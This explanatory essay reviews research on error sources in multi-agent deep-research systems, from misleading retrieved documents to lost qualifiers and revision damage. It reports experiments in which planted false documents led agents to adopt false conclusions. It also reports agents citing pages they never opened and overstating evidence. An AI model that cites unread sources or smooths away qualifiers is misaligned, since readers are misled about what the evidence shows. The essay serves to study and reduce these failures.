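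A report counted as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. Without the misleading documents, none of the reports from the six open-source combinations adopted the false conclusion. One misleading document raised the average rate to 54.7%, and five raised it only slightly more, to 58.3%. For Gemini, the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

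The effect also depended on when the documents arrived.

| When the misleading documents entered | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| During later searches | 44.2% |
| Just before the system wrote the report | 85.5% |

The systems were not equally exposed to the misleading documents in all three conditions. The team inserted the documents directly into a list of search results at the start and just before writing, but in the middle condition a document appeared only if it was relevant to one of the agent's own queries, so some runs may never have encountered one. The 44.2% rate therefore depends on both the chance of meeting a misleading document and the chance of believing it. The first and last conditions make a fairer comparison. The rate more than doubled between them, most likely because a system that meets a false document early still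 has time to find evidence against it. WebThinker adopted fewer false conclusions than DeerFlow when the documents came in the first search (27.7% against 53.3%), but it lost that advantage when they came just before writing (87.7% against 83.3%).

Zhu and colleagues also separate finding a document from believing it:

adoption rate = share of tasks in which the system retrieved a misleading document × share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion

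For the model Intern-S1-Pro, this gives 72% × 76.4% = 55% in WebThinker and 94% × 80.9% = 76% in DeerFlow. Most of the overall gap arose because WebThinker retrieved the documents less often, rather than because it was more sceptical of them. With Qwen3.5-397B, both systems retrieved them on nearly every task, and WebThinker adopted fewer conclusions after seeing them (51.0% against 61.9%). Only the overall gap for Intern-S1-Pro was statistically significant.

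DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to its writer, while WebThinker first condenses them into a memory. Zhu and colleagues suggest that condensing may remove misleading evidence. If so, shortening can remove false claims as well as qualifiers such as "in two of five hospitals". But it doesn't do so reliably, since in some runs WebThinker stored misleading evidence early and recalled it when writing.

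A source's format and stated institution mattered more than its position in the search results. When documents carrying a false conclusion were formatted as research papers, 61.0% of reports adopted the conclusion, compared with 37.5% when they were formatted as social media posts. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the adoption rate from 46.2% to 61.0% overall, and from 8% to 54% for Gemini. Moving documents from the back of the search results to the front changed the average rate by less than two percentage points.

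All three models in the main experiments judged each of these documents misleading when asked to check it separately with a search tool. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that all three models judged misleading, so this result doesn't show how often models would catch misleading pages in general. In the middle of a research task, the same models often failed to make that check. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar gap in tasks that an agent solved correctly until a misleading document was added. In runs where the agent adopted the false answer, its searches were shorter and covered fewer of the relevant records. This could mean that hasty agents are easier to mislead, or that an agent stops searching once it has found a ready-made answer.

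Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, given before the research began, to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second was an extra agent that searched for evidence on the important claims in the finished report, then corrected, qualified or removed those the evidence did not support.

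| Defence | Adoption rate, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Checking agent afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The defences helped, but how much depended on the model. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was still 62% with both defences, slightly worse than with either one alone. The checking agent searched the same collection that contained the misleading documents, so it could find them again and accept them as confirmation.

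Every run in this experiment included a misleading document that the system could find. The adoption rates don't measure how often real searches return such a document, so they can't be used to estimate how often published reports contain false conclusions.

### Pages left unopened and evidence left unused

Search results usually show a title and a short extract, or snippet, for each page. An agent can write a claim from the snippet and cite the page without opening it. If the snippet for the hospital evaluation reads "programme cut readmissions by 12%", an agent that doesn't open the page won't see the table listing all five hospitals. The citation will look sound, because the page exists and contains the figure. This is presumably why Anthropic instructs its subagents to open promising pages in full.

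Yu and colleagues found that their two models relied on search snippets in 17 and 20 of 100 BrowseComp tasks, but in no more than 5 GAIA tasks each. Both benchmarks ask for short answers. The team didn't measure reliance on snippets in their report-writing test, where citing an unopened page would matter more.

An agent may also open the wrong search result when the right one is listed. In an example from *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the correct answer was a mosque called Taj-ul-Masajid. The search results included three of the four pages with the necessary evidence, but the agent opened none of them. Instead, it twice read a section of a page listing the world's largest mosques, and it answered with a different mosque. In a multi-agent system, the subagent would return that answer to the orchestrator, which would have no sign that better pages had been available.

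An agent can open the right page and still fail to use it. The classification of retrieval failures in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) includes three kinds that happen after the search has found the information: failures to use it, to integrate it and to represent it. DeepHalluBench's scores for neglected evidence range from 0.10 for Salesforce to 0.48 for Grok, where 1 is the worst possible.

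Zhan and colleagues see two patterns in this neglect. The first is a preference for early evidence, which they call the anchor effect. The systems used far fewer retrieved passages later in a run, and the neglect score tended to rise, even when the documents found at that point were more relevant to the question. If a subagent found a press release about the two successful hospitals first and the full evaluation an hour later, the report might still follow the press release. Part of this pattern may be harmless, since later searches often confirm what an agent already has, and it doesn't need a second passage to support the same claim.

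This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result that documents had the greatest influence when they arrived last, but the two studies measure different things. Zhan and colleagues measure how agents use all the passages retrieved over a whole run, most of which offer only partial evidence. Zhu and colleagues inserted documents that directly answered the user's question, when no research remained to contradict them. An agent could easily overlook a late table of hospital results and still rely on a late document that states a conclusion.

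The second pattern is a preference for repeated evidence. Zhan and colleagues compared small and large clusters of similar passages among the most relevant quarter. Overall, the systems ignored 83.6% of the small clusters and 74.4% of the large ones, and each of the six systems ignored a larger share of the small clusters. In the manager's case, the 12% reduction might appear in a press release, an abstract and several news stories, while the result from the other three hospitals appears once, in a table. The systems would then be more likely to ignore the result from the other three hospitals.

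However, the measure could produce this difference even if systems had no preference for repeated evidence. A cluster counts as used if any one of its passages is used, so larger clusters have more chances to count. If every passage independently had a 10% chance of being used, a system would ignore 90% of single-passage clusters but only 0.9^4, or about 66%, of four-passage clusters. This effect could easily account for a gap of nine percentage points. A preference for repeated evidence is plausible, but these figures don't establish it.

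### Whether early errors cause the later ones

Zhan and colleagues name propagation as a main cause of failure, but their table seems to contradict this. Between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination, which is fewer than three in a run with 155 actions.

This is because they measure propagation in two ways. Suppose a subagent's notes wrongly state that readmissions fell in all five hospitals. If the agent then plans a search for "how to extend the programme nationwide", it has acted on a hallucination, and the action counts towards the percentage in the table. Repeating the claim in the final report doesn't count, because it isn't an action.

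The second measurement does capture the repeated claim. It is a graph that links an earlier false claim to any later false claim that follows logically from it, and to any action that relies on it. Its figures are shares of the errors, not of all actions. Only Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce exposed enough of their intermediate work for this analysis. Zhan and colleagues divided each run into three equal stages and found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first stage.

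The figure of a little over 57% is weak evidence that early mistakes are especially harmful, because the order of events produces much of it. Suppose errors are spread evenly over a run and any two are equally likely to be linked, with the earlier one counted as the source. Both errors fall outside the first third with probability (2/3)², or 4/9, so the source falls inside it with probability 5/9, or about 56%. We would therefore expect a figure close to the observed one even if early errors were no more likely than others to lead to further errors.

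The links in the graph also don't prove that one error caused another. If one false claim follows from another, the agent may have derived the second from the first or taken both from the same misreading, and the graph would show the same link in either case. Researchers could test causation more convincingly by correcting an early error, rerunning the system from that point, and counting how many later errors disappear.

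Zhan and colleagues also asked a language model to identify the earliest error that caused each short-answer run to fail. The error it identified was often a fabrication in the agent's intermediate notes. These judgements may be unreliable, because on the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, models using a purpose-built auditing method correctly located the first error in only 20 to 24% of runs. Zhan and colleagues gave their model a timeline with hallucinations already marked, which should make the task easier, but they don't report how accurate it was.

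Human annotators found errors at somewhat different stages. Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs on short-answer tasks, using two agent frameworks and three models, and divided each run into segments. Language models proposed possible errors, and experts reviewed them. Only 2.9% of search segments contained an error, compared with 60.5% of segments in which the agent chose between candidate answers and 51.8% of those in which it produced the final answer.

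These figures partly reflect the definition of an error. Wang and colleagues count only mistaken or unsupported judgements that affect the path to the answer, not failed searches or tentative guesses. A poor query can therefore leave an agent with the wrong candidates, but they record the error only when the agent commits to one of them. Of the runs that gave the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one error, compared with 97.3% of those that failed.

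### The system published as multi-agent

Salesforce's system is the only one of the six in DeepHalluBench that its developers have published as multi-agent. *Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning agent that divides the question and four search agents that specialise in the general web, academic work, GitHub and LinkedIn.

It had the lowest score for neglected evidence but the highest rates of misattribution and ignored restrictions. Its errors also tended to come later, with over 40% in the last third of the run. The division of labour might explain this profile. Specialised agents may each use their small share of evidence thoroughly but lose track of restrictions and sources as they pass work to one another.

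The results can't support that explanation, because the Salesforce system differs from the others in more than its division of labour. Zhan and colleagues think its low neglect score may come from retrieving less material. The other five are commercial products, and some may divide the work internally too. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to give the same model the same sources and budget, and change only whether one agent or several did the work.

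In the closest thing to such a control, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce system on 20 of the questions and changed nothing else. The share of propagation in the late stage went from 43.4% to 42.7%, and the measure of early-evidence use from 38.9% to 39.4%. They conclude that these patterns come from the workflow. That is a reasonable reading for these two models, but the workflow also includes the prompts, the search tools and the way the system stores its notes, so the experiment doesn't show that the use of several agents is responsible.

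## Errors added when findings are summarised and written up

Errors can enter a report even when a subagent finds the right page and reads it correctly. The subagent usually passes on its findings in a summary, which another agent may shorten again before anyone writes the report. Each shortening can drop the words that limit a finding, and the writer can then overstate it. Later revisions can also remove correct statements from the draft.

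### The readmissions claim in two summaries and a draft

Suppose the subagent opens the hospital evaluation and reads all forty pages, including the table of results for the five hospitals. It sends a summary to another agent, which merges the findings of several subagents and passes the merged notes to the writer. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), LangChain's Open Deep Research similarly has separate agents for research, summarising, compressing the findings and writing the report.

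| Stage | Wording of the finding | Link to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Readmissions fell by 12% in two of five hospitals and did not fall in the other three | The table itself |
| Subagent's summary | One evaluation found 12% fewer readmissions in two of five hospitals | The document's title |
| Merged notes | Evaluations found up to 12% fewer readmissions | A list of eight titles |
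| Draft | Programmes of this kind cut readmissions by 12% | None yet |

In this invented example, the overclaim appeared only when the writer dropped "up to" from "up to 12%". No agent made up a figure. The subagent's line is accurate, although it leaves open whether readmissions in the other three hospitals fell by less or not at all. The merging agent had to cover several evaluations in one sentence, and its "up to 12%" is also true.

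The sentence's link to its source weakened during summarising and drafting, so the citation agent has to work out again which passage it came from. If the agent searches the documents for "12%", it will probably find the evaluation and cite it, giving the overclaim a citation to a real source that contains the right figure.

Some chains are longer, such as the one in GraphRAG, a system that answers questions about a collection of documents. Microsoft's *VeriTrail*, a method for tracing claims through multi-step processes, uses GraphRAG as an example. A language model writes short descriptions of the entities and relationships in each piece of text, then merges descriptions of the same item. It then writes reports on groups of related items, drafts partial answers from those reports, and combines the partial answers into a final one. The model may have to preserve a qualifier through five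 rewritings for it to reach the user. VeriTrail takes a graph of the completed process as its input, so it needs a record of the intermediate texts.

Without such a record, the next agent has no way to notice the loss. Imagine a second evaluation in which readmissions fell by 12% in all five hospitals. The merged notes could describe it in exactly the same words. A writer that sees only those notes receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot treat the two evaluations differently, however capable it is. Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality:

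I(evaluation; draft) ≤ I(evaluation; notes)

Here, I is mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. The inequality holds if the notes are the writer's only source of knowledge about the evaluation. Rewriting the notes can't add information about the hospitals, but the writer can get more by reading the evaluation itself.

A missing qualifier also leaves no visible gap. "Evaluations found up to 12% fewer readmissions" is a complete sentence and gives the writer no reason to look further. If the merging agent had added "results differed between hospitals", the writer would have had a reason to check how they differed.

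### How a summary changes a decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites *LLM as a broken telephone* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that repeated rewriting by language models can distort a source cumulatively. Lee and colleagues themselves studied a single round of summarising, and asked whether a reader of the summary would reach the same decision as a reader of the full document.

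They collected 300 sections of quarterly filings in which large American companies explain their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. A language model summarised each document to about 4% of its length. Another model, which they call the decision model, read either the original or the summary and gave probabilities for a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the most likely view as the decision. Their main measure is the share of decisions that changed:

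flip rate = documents for which the summary led to a different decision ÷ all documents

They also measured smaller shifts in the probabilities, by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. Suppose a model that reads the full hospital evaluation gives 20% to adopting the programme, 60% to a trial and 20% to declining it. After reading a summary, it gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The shift is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.30, and the decision has flipped from a trial to adoption.

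A decision model can also change its mind on reading the same text again, so Lee and colleagues measured that as a baseline.

| Text given to the decision model | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary with an ordinary instruction | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary with an instruction to keep qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
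| Better supported of two summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The ordinary summaries changed decisions about four times as often as rereading did, and they could do so without containing anything false. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and labelled each as a headline result, context that qualifies a result, or routine background. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries.

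To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers restored some of the omitted facts to summaries that had flipped a decision. For the filings, this brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16 to 19% when they added the same number of background or randomly chosen facts. Missing context seems to explain part of the effect, but well under half of the flips. For the calls, the gap was smaller (33% against 19 to 27%), and those summaries had kept most of their context.

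When Lee and colleagues raised the summary limit from 5 bullet points to 40 on a subset of the documents, the probabilities moved closer to those from the full text, but decisions still flipped much more often than on rereading. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time, so a team that changes the model behind its subagents could change a report's conclusions without changing any source.

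The flip rate treats the decision based on the full document as correct, but that decision may be wrong, because a model can also overlook things when it reads forty pages. Lee and colleagues compared summaries with full documents in a commercial forecasting product. Ordinary summaries gave worse predictions of share returns than the full documents did, but summaries that an agent had selected by checking them against the source gave predictions 8.3% better than the full documents, on a correlation measure. A good summary may help a reader, then. The flip-rate experiments also involved only one summary and one kind of decision, so they don't show how losses add up over several handoffs.

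### Sending more than a summary

Anthropic advises saving a subagent's full output in a file and passing the lead agent a reference to it. This keeps the lead's context short and lets the writing agent recover details lost in the summary, such as which hospitals improved. It works only if the file contains the table with those details and the writing agent opens the file, which a summary like "12% fewer readmissions" gives it little reason to do.

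Language models often cite documents without opening them. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined 65 reports from each of two models with web search. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Each model wrote more than forty of its reports without opening any of the cited pages. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. The cited documents were web pages, and an agent might treat files from its own subagents differently, but these results are a reason not to assume that agents read the evidence available to them.

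A safeguard that takes less work is to send the source's exact words along with the finding. In *Attributable by Construction*, a 2026 paper on summarising several documents, a model extracts each claim together with a word-for-word quotation and the document's identifier. A program then searches the document for the quotation. If it finds no exact match, it accepts a sufficiently similar passage, and if it finds neither, it drops the claim. The model doesn't give the quotation's position, because models miscount positions and invent passages.

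The match establishes that the quoted words exist, but the claim may still be broader than the quotation. A subagent could pair the claim "the programme cut readmissions by 12%" with the quotation "readmissions fell by 12% in two of the five hospitals", and the pair would pass the check. The writer could still see the difference, because it would have both texts. If the subagent had quoted only "readmissions fell by 12%", the writer could not tell from the quotation that the figure applied to only two hospitals.

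### Conclusions that are stronger than the sources

Even a writer with good evidence can overstate it. Singha Roy and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), who tested ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and found that the models were nearly five times more likely than human writers to overgeneralise. A research report combines many sources, so its writer also has to decide what to conclude when those sources disagree.

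Singha Roy and colleagues call the resulting error smoothing, a form of overclaiming. A claim is smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, and some of that evidence supports at least part of the conclusion, but the whole conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. They measure smoothing with SmoothScore, which has several steps.

A model first extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping the strength and scope of the original wording. Two agents then go through every document the report cites. The support agent collects evidence for each conclusion, while the skeptic agent looks for anything that qualifies, limits or contradicts it. Each piece of evidence includes a quotation and a rating of its strength. Another step groups the evidence by the part of the conclusion it bears on. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 1 means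 no smoothing, 3 or more means material smoothing, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. A score of 5 can also mean that the conclusion has no support at all, but such scores were rare.

Given the conclusion "the programme cuts readmissions by 12%", the support agent would return results from the two hospitals that improved, and the skeptic agent would return results from the three that didn't. Both sets of results would fall under an aspect such as "consistency between hospitals", and the judge would detect that the conclusion leaves out the three hospitals that didn't improve.

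Seven systems were tested on questions selected by hand from four existing datasets because answering them requires combining several documents. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest figures across the datasets.

| System | Mean score | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.66–1.95 | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82–1.93 | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
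| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

(The GPT and Claude models had web search. DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents.)

At least 22% of conclusions were materially smoothed in every combination of system and dataset, and for Gemini the share was 85 to 93%. These percentages cover only a report's main conclusions, the part that matters to the hospital manager, and aren't hallucination rates for all its claims.

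The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between systems. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, giving the same score to 58% of them and scores within one point of each other to 96%. The judge agreed with one of them about as often. But when the judge gave a warning, meaning a score of 3 or more, that person also scored the conclusion 3 or more only 62% of the time.

Gemini cites about two to five times as many documents as Luna or Sol, which gives the skeptic agent more places to find a counterexample. Across the systems, reports that cited more documents tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance). When Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports from the same system, the correlation was only 0.03. QUEST also smoothed heavily while citing only about ten documents per report. So the number of documents is unlikely to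 be the main cause, although comparisons within one system can't fully rule it out if that system always cites a similar number.

The score doesn't account for documents that a report doesn't cite. If the writer cites only a press release about the two successful hospitals, the skeptic agent will never see the full evaluation. The conclusion could then score well because the report left out the source that would have undermined it.

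Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns in the smoothed conclusions. Some extend a result beyond the conditions studied. One model, for example, turned specific comparisons between image-recognition systems into a general claim that one type needs far fewer parameters and less computing power. Others combine separate findings into a claim that no study tested. For example, a model might write that a discharge programme and extra night staff will together cut readmissions by 20%, when one study tested the programme and another the staffing. Others present an open question as settled, using phrases such as "definitively proves". Asking which of two approaches is better seems to encourage smoothing, perhaps because the model drops qualifications to justify a choice.

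They also tested two ways of reducing smoothing, using 61 of the questions. They either gave the model the full text of the documents it had originally cited or added instructions to match each claim to the evidence.

| What the model received | Luna, materially smoothed | Sonnet 5, materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
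| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, but the two together removed more than half of the material smoothing. This makes sense if a writer needs both the qualifier and a reason to use it. In a multi-agent system, a writer that receives only summaries may be unable to qualify its claims as instructed, because the summaries have dropped the qualifiers. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the agents writing the summaries should get the instruction too.

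### One writer or several

A developer also has to decide whether one agent writes the whole report or several write sections in parallel. In a report on a hospital programme, a single writer can define the programme once and refer back to it. It can also notice that the section on costs assumes a benefit that, according to the section on effects, was found in only two hospitals. But a single writer needs all the findings in one context, which usually means shorter summaries, and an error near the start may affect the rest of the report.

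Section writers can finish sooner, and each can work with more source text because it needs only the evidence for its own part. However, the writer of the staffing section doesn't know how the effects section describes the 12% result, so the two sections may contradict each other. Each writer may also introduce the programme from scratch, which lengthens the report and repeats the same few claims. Repeats of well-supported claims also lower the hallucination rate, as other padding does, unless a checker removes duplicates.

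Suppose three sections mention the readmissions result, and an agent has a 10% chance of dropping "in two of five hospitals" when it first chooses its wording. A single writer who reuses that wording has a 10% chance of dropping the phrase from all three sections, whereas three section writers choosing independently each have a 10% chance of dropping it from their own section.

| Arrangement | All three mentions keep the qualifier | Mentions disagree | All three drop it |
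|---|---|---|---|
| One writer | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Three section writers | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |

Both arrangements produce 0.3 faulty mentions on average. The section writers are much more likely to produce a contradiction, but a contradiction gives an editor a reason to check the source. A single writer's error looks consistent throughout the report. If the merged notes had already lost the qualifier, all the section writers would probably repeat the same overclaim, and parallel writing would lose this advantage.

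Some designs combine the two. *Nomad* (2026), a system for open-ended research, first gives one model the full record of the investigation, including the contents of every cited document, and asks it for a detailed outline. It then expands the planned sections using a database of citations, keeping each section to a stated line of argument. A shared outline can prevent repetition by assigning each finding to one section, but a section writer may still choose stronger wording than the outline did, so a final pass over the whole report would still be useful. The case for either arrangement seems to rest mostly on such reasoning, not on tests that vary only the number of writers and keep the evidence and model the same.

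### Settling the claims before the prose

Another way to limit the writer's errors is to decide what the report will claim before drafting it. Liu, Li and colleagues observe in *EviReport* that a model writing a long report in one go tends to miss core facts and misstate numbers. Their system first organises the evidence into small units, each linked to its source, and retrieves the relevant ones for the report.

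Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, take this much further for reports on statistical results. Their method, claim-locked reporting, starts from a structured record of already computed results. A program called the claim builder turns this record into a list of permitted claims. Each entry holds a pointer to the evidence, the numbers, the direction of the effect and the strongest language the report may use. An auditor checks the entries for known risks, such as a result that disappears when the analysis accounts for another variable. A controller can weaken the permitted language or exclude a claim, but cannot strengthen one. Finally, a program inserts the numbers and directions, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

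For the hospital evaluation, the entry would contain "12%", "fell", "two of five hospitals" and an instruction to use cautious language. The writer could explain how the programme works but couldn't apply the result to all hospitals, at least in the parts of the text that the software controls.

One example comes from a brain-imaging study of obesity. The main analysis found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight participants. After adjustment for body mass index, only 8 remained. A writing agent that can choose which results to report could include the 10,041 and omit the 8. Claim-locked reporting keeps both numbers together in one claim and forbids the phrase "independent obesity effect".

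Their main test measures whether repeated runs on the same results report the same numbers:

overlap = numbers that appear in both reports ÷ numbers that appear in either

If one report contains the numbers 12%, 2 and 5, and another contains only 12% and 2, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. Claim-locked reporting was compared with a method in which a program fills in a template but the language model still selects the findings. Claim-locked reporting raised the overlap by 37.4 percentage points on brain-imaging reports and by 20.5 points on reports of clinical trials. A program fills in the text in both methods, so most of the gain probably comes from no longer letting the model select the findings.

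High overlap doesn't make a report correct. If the record omitted the three hospitals where nothing improved, every run would omit them too. A web research system also has no ready-made record, so an agent would have to extract one from pages of prose, with all the risks of the earlier steps. The clinical-trial test also excluded findings of no significant difference, which are the ones a report on the hospital programme would be most likely to omit.

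### What revision breaks

After reading the report, the hospital manager might ask for a paragraph on staffing. The system adds it but removes any mention of the three hospitals where readmissions didn't fall. Chen and colleagues tested how often this happens.

They gave five research systems questions for which experts had written lists of points that a good report should cover. After each system had written its report, it received one of three kinds of feedback: a request to add or correct something, a request to change the format, or just an instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. A judge model scored each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered, before and after the revision. The break rate is the share of previously covered points whose score fell:

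break rate = covered points that got worse ÷ all points covered before

| System | Requested content added | Break rate, content request | Break rate, format request | Break rate, reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
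| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The systems nearly always did what the user asked, but they also damaged between 16% and 28% of what they had already covered, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. In the repair-and-spoil model, the repair rate is high for the one problem the user points out, but the spoil rate applies to everything else. If a report covers 20 points and a request for one more damages 30% of them, the user gains one point and six others get worse. The net loss is less than five points, because some of those six lose only part of their coverage and the revision may improve other points by chance. Even so, a request for one missing point lowered total coverage for four of the five systems on all three datasets, by as much as 11.5 percentage points.

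Chen and colleagues also measured the share of cited claims that the cited sources supported. When Sonar was told only to reflect and revise, its share fell by 56 to 67 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A request to change the format, which shouldn't affect the evidence, reduced OpenAI's share by 9 to 20 points.

This may happen because each system rewrites the whole report, so it can alter passages that the user never mentioned. Over up to four rounds of feedback, the systems kept changing unrelated content and lost some earlier edits. Neither better prompts nor a separate subagent for revision solved the problem. The tests used o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and other older models, so the rates may be lower today. A judge that scores the same passage differently on two readings would also raise the measured break rate.

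Revising single sentences also carries risks. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a method that can only delete unsupported text with methods that can also substitute a sentence from the source or rewrite the claim. According to one judge model, deletion reduced the hallucination rate by 39.2 percentage points and the rewriting method by 28.4. Deletion also came first with two other judges, though with one of them the reductions were only 4.3 points for deletion and 1.5 for rewriting. One failed repair replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a source sentence about its menu, which gave the text a source but lost the original point.

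This measure favours deletion, as in the earlier example of the 200-claim report. For the manager, replacing "the programme cuts readmissions by 12%" with the correct result would be much more useful than removing the sentence, but a model can make a new mistake while writing the replacement. Lee and colleagues met the same problem when they let an agent edit summaries after checking them. The edits tended to break the context that the summaries had preserved, so in the final version the agent could only choose between summaries.

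Models revise reports better when they are given the relevant evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their own reports without searching again, then scored the results against expert-written criteria. With no extra material, scores rose by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5. With the full text of the cited documents, they rose by 4.1 and 9.7 points. The evidence collected by the support and skeptic agents was a tenth to a fifth as long as the documents but did at least as well, raising scores by 4.4 and 12.0 points. The revised reports were at least twice as long as the originals, and some points could have got worse even though the average score rose. Still, the result suggests that a short handoff can be useful if an agent has deliberately selected evidence both for and against a finding.

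## Dividing a question among agents: what it prevents and what it introduces

The main benefits of dividing a question among several agents are that each agent has less to read and the system as a whole can read more. But each handoff is another point where a qualifier such as "in two of five hospitals" can be lost. The agents also don't see one another's evidence, and some questions can only be answered by considering that evidence together.

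*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (2025) names three sources of loss when models work on long inputs. Model noise is the decline in one model's performance as its input grows. Task noise arises when the parts of a task depend on one another, and aggregator noise arises when an agent combines the partial results. Splitting the input should reduce model noise but introduce the other two.

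### What smaller parts make easier

A subagent starts with an almost empty context, which should spare it some of the decline that Sinha and colleagues measured over long runs. The subagent researching costs starts without the forty-page evaluation or any mistakes the first subagent made while reading it. This benefit may be shrinking, since a long context alone did little harm to the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

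Several agents can also cover more sources than one. Anthropic gives the example of finding every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. Its multi-agent system divided the work among subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. This task is unusually easy to divide because an agent can look up one company's directors without knowing another's.

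Separate contexts can keep an error within one branch. In the snooker example, if three subagents had looked for the match independently, a bad guess by one would not have steered the other two.

Small parts are also easier to check. A checker can find how readmissions changed at each of the five hospitals in a single table, but can't look up whether programmes like this work.

### What no subagent can see

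A subagent can't tell that the orchestrator divided the question badly. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others investigated supply chains in 2025. If the hospital manager's question is divided into effects, costs and staffing, no subagent is assigned to check whether the hospitals in the evaluation resemble the manager's own. The report would lack that answer even if all three subagents did excellent work.

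Two subagents can also make assumptions that don't fit together. Suppose the 12% refers to readmissions within 30 days of discharge, but the costs subagent finds a hospital's annual spending on all readmissions. If the writer takes 12% of that spending as the saving, it produces a figure that neither source supports, even though both subagents reported accurately.

Some evidence matters only when combined with other evidence. Suppose the two hospitals that improved had also hired extra night nurses in the month the programme began. The staffing subagent finds this in a local newspaper and records it as a fact about staffing, while the effects subagent reports the 12% fall. An agent that had read both documents might suspect that the nurses explained the fall, but neither subagent has read both.

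Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that compares agent systems with gene networks, puts this formally. Let s and s′ be two possible situations, o what a subagent can observe, and f the best answer to its part of the question. Working in parallel can cost accuracy if there are situations for which

o(s) = o(s′) but f(s) ≠ f(s′)

In the example, the hospitals hired nurses in situation s but not in situation s′. The effects subagent reads the same evaluation in both situations, so it gives the same answer, although a better answer exists in one of them. A more capable model would do no better unless it looked for other explanations.

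The merging agent can connect the two findings only if the subagents' summaries include both details, but the staffing subagent might report only how many nurses each hospital employs. The merging agent also has little basis for judging which findings are reliable, because a figure copied from a table looks the same in a subagent's notes as one guessed from a search snippet.

### Cognition's objection and the reply

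*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argues broadly against multi-agent systems because of problems like these. Yan imagines several agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

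Yan argues that giving every subagent the original request would not solve this, because real requests develop over long conversations and any detail in them can affect how an agent should interpret its part. Yan therefore recommends that agents share their full records, not just individual messages. Even then, two subagents working at the same time can choose clashing visual styles because, as Yan puts it, "actions carry implicit decisions", and neither subagent can see the other's.

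Yan therefore advises developers to rule out, by default, designs that break these principles. The simplest alternative is one agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks too long for that agent's context window, Yan suggests using a separate model to condense the history, but concedes that this is hard to get right. Condensing the history also brings back the risk that a summary drops a qualifier.

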